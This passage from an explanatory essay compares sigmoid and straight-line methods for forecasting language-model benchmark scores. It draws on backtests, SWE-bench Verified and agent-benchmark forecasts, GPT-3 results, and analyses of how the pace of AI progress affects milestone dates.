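Two of the six methods fit a sigmoid directly to compute or release date. The other four use the indirect method described earlier, in which a straight line predicts a general ability score and a sigmoid converts it into a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two ability scores. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

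The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

None of the six methods fits a straight line to accuracy itself, so the test cannot show whether a line would have done better. The methods use a line only for ability. If ability is cx + d and the benchmark score is a logistic function of e × ability + f, then the score is a logistic function of ecx + (ed + f), which is also a logistic curve in x. All three methods that start from release date therefore forecast with the same shape of curve. Their errors range from 8.2 to 12.5 points because they use different data to set the steepness and midpoint. The direct method has only the frontier models' scores on one benchmark, while the methods that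 first estimate ability can use every model to fit the sigmoid.

A close fit in the first step did not guarantee a good forecast. The lines from compute and date to ability all had an R² of at least 0.91, so they accounted for at least 91 percent of the variation in ability among frontier models. Even so, one of them, the line from compute to Elo, led to the worst forecasts of the six.

Pimpale and colleagues also tested the sigmoid step alone by giving it the later models' actual ability scores. Its predictions were still off by an average of 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo, across all models rather than only frontier ones. Even a forecaster who knew the next models' exact ability scores should therefore have expected to miss a benchmark score by about 7 points.

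These results provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and each contained few frontier models. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be noise.

### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents by predicting Elo from date and scores from Elo. They chose Elo over PC-1 because nearly all leading models had a public Elo rating. They made separate forecasts for their own simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds.

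| Benchmark | Scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Milestone | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 90% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Simple | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Best public | 66% | 90% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | METR's | 0.73 | 1 (expert level) | December 2026 |

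The intervals around the dates are wide. For SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds, the 95 percent interval runs from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench it covers nearly eight years.

OpenAI's February 2026 article on the flaws in SWE-bench Verified put the best reported score at 80.9 percent, six points below the forecast of 87. The typical error in the backtest was larger, at 9.5 points. The forecast was too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were fitted almost entirely to models from before developers began training for long reasoning.

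The benchmark's faulty tasks probably explain much of the shortfall. A score of 87 percent is above the audited ceiling of 83.6, so a model could reach it only by passing some faulty tasks. If the record-holding model passed 31 of the roughly 82 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done, it solved about 89 percent of the sound ones. The forecast would then have been about right for the sound tasks.

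The 80.9 percent score cannot be used to grade the forecast of 54 percent, which was for a simple scaffold that stops after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The choice of scaffold affects the forecasts more than the choice of curve. The forecast for the simple scaffold reaches 90 percent accuracy 22 months later than the one for the best scaffolds. With the simple scaffold, the forecasts of 54 percent and of the date for 90 percent imply a logistic curve that rises by about 2.1 points a month at 54 percent. A straight line with that slope would reach 90 percent in June 2027, seven months before the curve.

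### A backtest on GPT-3

The scores that OpenAI published with GPT-3 allow a small test of both curves on the same data. All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Predicting the largest model's score from a curve fitted to the other seven means extrapolating to about 13 times the compute of the second-largest model, or 1.1 orders of magnitude.

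The table omits ANLI, one of the three tests whose scores appear earlier, because the seven smaller models all scored near chance on it. For the other two tests, the table includes logistic fits by both logit regression and nonlinear least squares.

| Test | Line | Logistic, logit regression | Logistic, least squares | GPT-3's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, one example | 40 | 46 | 43 | 34.3 |
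| Two-digit addition, few-shot | 54 | 74 | nearly 100 | 100.0 |

The line predicted the DROP score more closely than the logistic curve, which did better on addition. Both predictions for DROP were too high because the gains were already shrinking. The line fitted to the smaller models rises 8.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters the score rose only about 4.5 points per tenfold increase. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gets steeper until it reaches 50 percent, so it overshot by more than the line did. Part of the slowdown in gains may come from the choice of axis, since plotting scores against parameters makes the smallest models look better than they should.

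On addition, the six smallest models scored below 12 percent and the seventh scored 55.5 percent. A logistic curve fitted by least squares follows this jump closely, while logit regression gives more weight to the low scores, so its curve is flatter. The two logistic forecasts differ by about 26 points, which is more than the difference between the line's forecast and the lower of the two.

Two tests are far too few to establish which curve is better in general. But they show that the better curve can depend on the benchmark, even when the models, compute and forecast distance are the same.

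### Averages and shared abilities

Forecasts of average scores have been more accurate than forecasts of scores on single tasks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) examined this using BIG-bench. According to Pimpale and colleagues, compute predicted the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. Finnveden's forecasts from GPT-3 had a similar outcome. The average stayed on trend, but some categories scored above trend and others below.

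*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses what benchmarks have in common to predict scores. Ruan and colleagues arranged scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and found that the first principal component, PC-1, explained about 80 percent of the variation. Their method keeps three components as measures of ability. Within a family of models, these measures rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a sigmoid converts them into a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues took PC-1 and the sigmoid step from this paper.

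The method lets a forecaster combine model families that turn compute into ability at different rates. But the forecaster has to test some models from a new family before predicting the rest, so the method is more useful for predicting a larger version of a known model than for predicting what an unknown developer will release in two years.

Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar analysis on thousands of models. Their top three components explained about 95 percent of the variation, but only the main one rose clearly with training compute. Adding components therefore helps a forecaster describe current models, but compute alone gives little basis for predicting the extra ones.

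Ho and colleagues use a single ability score for each model. In their comparison, described earlier, a clipped straight line explained slightly more of the variation than a sigmoid, but the sigmoid had the better AIC. These results seem contradictory at first because both versions have 253 parameters.

The two measures probably disagree because they come from different data. Ho and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the scores into ten parts and predicts each part from a fit to the other nine. The typical errors they report, 9.9 points for the sigmoid and 9.7 for the line, appear to be for these held-out scores. Converting the AIC values with the usual formula gives errors of about 7.1 points for the sigmoid and 7.2 for the line on the scores used for fitting. The sigmoid's advantage on the fitted scores and the line's advantage on the held-out scores are both too small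 to matter.

Standard cross-validation does not separate old models from new ones. When it hides one of GPT-5's scores, for example, the fit can still estimate GPT-5's ability from its scores on other benchmarks. The test therefore shows that either shape can fill gaps in a table of scores, but not whether either can predict the scores of models that do not exist yet.

### Limits that hold from one generation to the next

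Zhang and colleagues did separate old models from new ones in the test described earlier. They divided models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, ending in March 2025, and checked each period's 98 percent limit against the next period's models. The average error of 2.2 percentage points is in the share of models that stayed below the limit, not in the predicted scores.

On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA, the share of new models that exceeded the old limit stayed within about two percentage points of the target. The share was higher than the method allows on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition math problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

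A second analysis, by Zhang and colleagues, shows how far the upper limit on mathematics scores moved. They estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

A sigmoid fitted to early models could have described the relation between model size and mathematics scores well and still have given a very poor forecast, because better training changed that relation. MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge than mathematics benchmarks do, and large models have kept a clear advantage on it.

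Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. The old limits were still above the best new scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. This test covers a longer period, but it is easy to pass because a limit that is much too high would also stay above every score.

Within the range of compute already observed, the exact shape of the curve made little difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each fitted limit matched later scores, using the same lopsided loss as in the fitting. The sigmoid had a loss of 4.93 (in thousandths), a more flexible curve had 4.92, and a staircase with one constant level for each range of compute had 5.00. Knowing a model's compute mattered more, since a single level that ignored compute had a clearly higher loss of 6.23.

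### Forecasts within a training run

Forecasts are easiest when the training recipe stays the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that a sigmoid fitted to the first half of its longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, closely predicted the scores in the second half. For a larger model, a sigmoid fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted scores up to 45,000. In several shorter runs, fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours gave good predictions up to 16,000.

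The team preferred sigmoids to power laws because the fits were more stable. On the longest run, the sigmoid's ceiling stayed the same whether the fit began at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, while the power law's ceiling moved a long way. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to scores from late in the run, between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. The two curves are similar there because a sigmoid turns into a power law near its ceiling. They differ on earlier scores because a power law can't describe a slow start.

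This is good evidence for sigmoids, but for a narrower kind of forecast than when models will reach a benchmark milestone. The team scored the model on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from its own training collection, with 16 answers to each. The problems were new to the model but very similar to those it was training on. The team calls performance on other kinds of test an open question. In some runs with small batches of training problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

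The ceiling also depends on the training recipe as much as on the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the older recipe would have mistaken its ceiling for the limit of what training could achieve. Some recipes also broke down during training, which a curve that only rises cannot predict. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers were getting cut off for length.

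The run to 100,000 GPU-hours extended to twice the compute used for the fit, and the larger model's run extended to 2.8 times. The straight line has also succeeded over such distances. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described at the start, it did better than the S-curve for the model trained only on mathematics. The Apple team's test of a power law for accuracy went further, to 6.7 times the compute, and the GPT-3 backtest above went to 13 times. The logistic curve for the five invented models reaches 90 percent only at about 2,000 times the compute of the largest model, far beyond the range of any of these tests.

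### Why some researchers find accuracy hard to predict

Zhang and colleagues say that benchmark accuracy is noisier and harder to predict than loss, citing *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The reasons they list include differences in training data and model design, quirks of the tests, and a loose connection between loss and accuracy.

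On multiple-choice tests, lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 40 percent and the most likely wrong option 35 percent, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 45 percent and the wrong one 50 percent. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy on such a test, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change, and average loss on ordinary text contains little information about that. Ho and colleagues summarise the 2024 paper as showing that predictability depends on the metric used to score a task.

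Zhang and colleagues found some of the same irregularity in their own data, where base models with more training compute often scored lower than those with less. The relationship between compute and scores was much more regular for the best models after further training. Their data also include extreme outliers. One model with 1 billion parameters, whose name includes the word "Benchmaxx", scored 83 percent on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they note that isolated jumps like this can come from leaked questions or from tuning a model to one test.

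Curves based on general ability also produce errors because they cannot account for a developer's priorities, such as a focus on coding. Ho and colleagues' fit predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse.

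The optimistic and pessimistic results mostly come from different kinds of prediction. Researchers have predicted accuracy well when they followed models trained with one recipe, averaged over many tasks, or looked only at the best of many models. They have done much worse at predicting how one new model will score on one test. Predicting the date when a model will first reach a given score is somewhere in between, because any developer's model can reach it but the score is on a single benchmark.

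### Errors from the curve and errors from the pace

A forecast over time can fail because the curve has the wrong shape or because models improve faster or slower than before. Ho and colleagues' ability scores measure progress without depending on any one benchmark, so researchers can use them to examine these two errors separately.

In their fit, the pace of improvement changes in April 2024. The ability of the best models rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 with an ability of 1.81. A forecaster who assumed the old pace from there would have predicted an ability of about 2.21 for the best model of August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had 2.65.

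An invented benchmark illustrates the effect on accuracy. A model with an ability of 2.2 scores 50 percent on it, the sigmoid has a steepness of 4 per unit of ability, and the straight line has the same slope as the sigmoid at 50 percent. If ability grows at the old pace, both curves predict a score of 51 percent for August 2025. At GPT-5's actual ability, the sigmoid gives 86 percent and the line gives 95. So if the sigmoid is the true curve, a forecast that assumes the old pace is 35 points too low, while one that uses the line with the correct ability is 9 points too high.

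The milestone dates show when the choice of curve becomes more important.

| Milestone and curve | At the old pace | At the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, line | September 2026 | August 2025 |
| 90%, sigmoid | February 2027 | October 2025 |
| 99%, line | December 2026 | September 2025 |
| 99%, sigmoid | November 2028 | September 2026 |

The change of pace moves the forecast date for 90 percent accuracy by 13 to 16 months, while the choice of curve moves it by at most 5 months. For 99 percent accuracy, the choice of curve can move the date by almost two years at the old pace, so the two errors are of similar size. The choice of curve would matter less on a steeper benchmark and more on a gentler one, but the change of pace would still have a large effect on both.

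The two errors can also cancel. A forecaster who used the line at the old pace would have expected 99 percent in December 2026. If the sigmoid and the new pace were correct, the true date would be September 2026, three months earlier. The forecast would look accurate even though both of its assumptions were wrong, so a single correct date is weak evidence for the curve used to predict it.

A change of pace is also hard to detect as it happens. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no change, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent in the worst conditions. The speed-up estimated from the real data falls just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration.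 When they added the sparser scores from before 2023, the estimate fell to about 1.7 times and the estimated date of the speed-up moved to the middle of 2024. METR's time horizons suggest a similar speed-up in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely, although both measures cover many of the same models.
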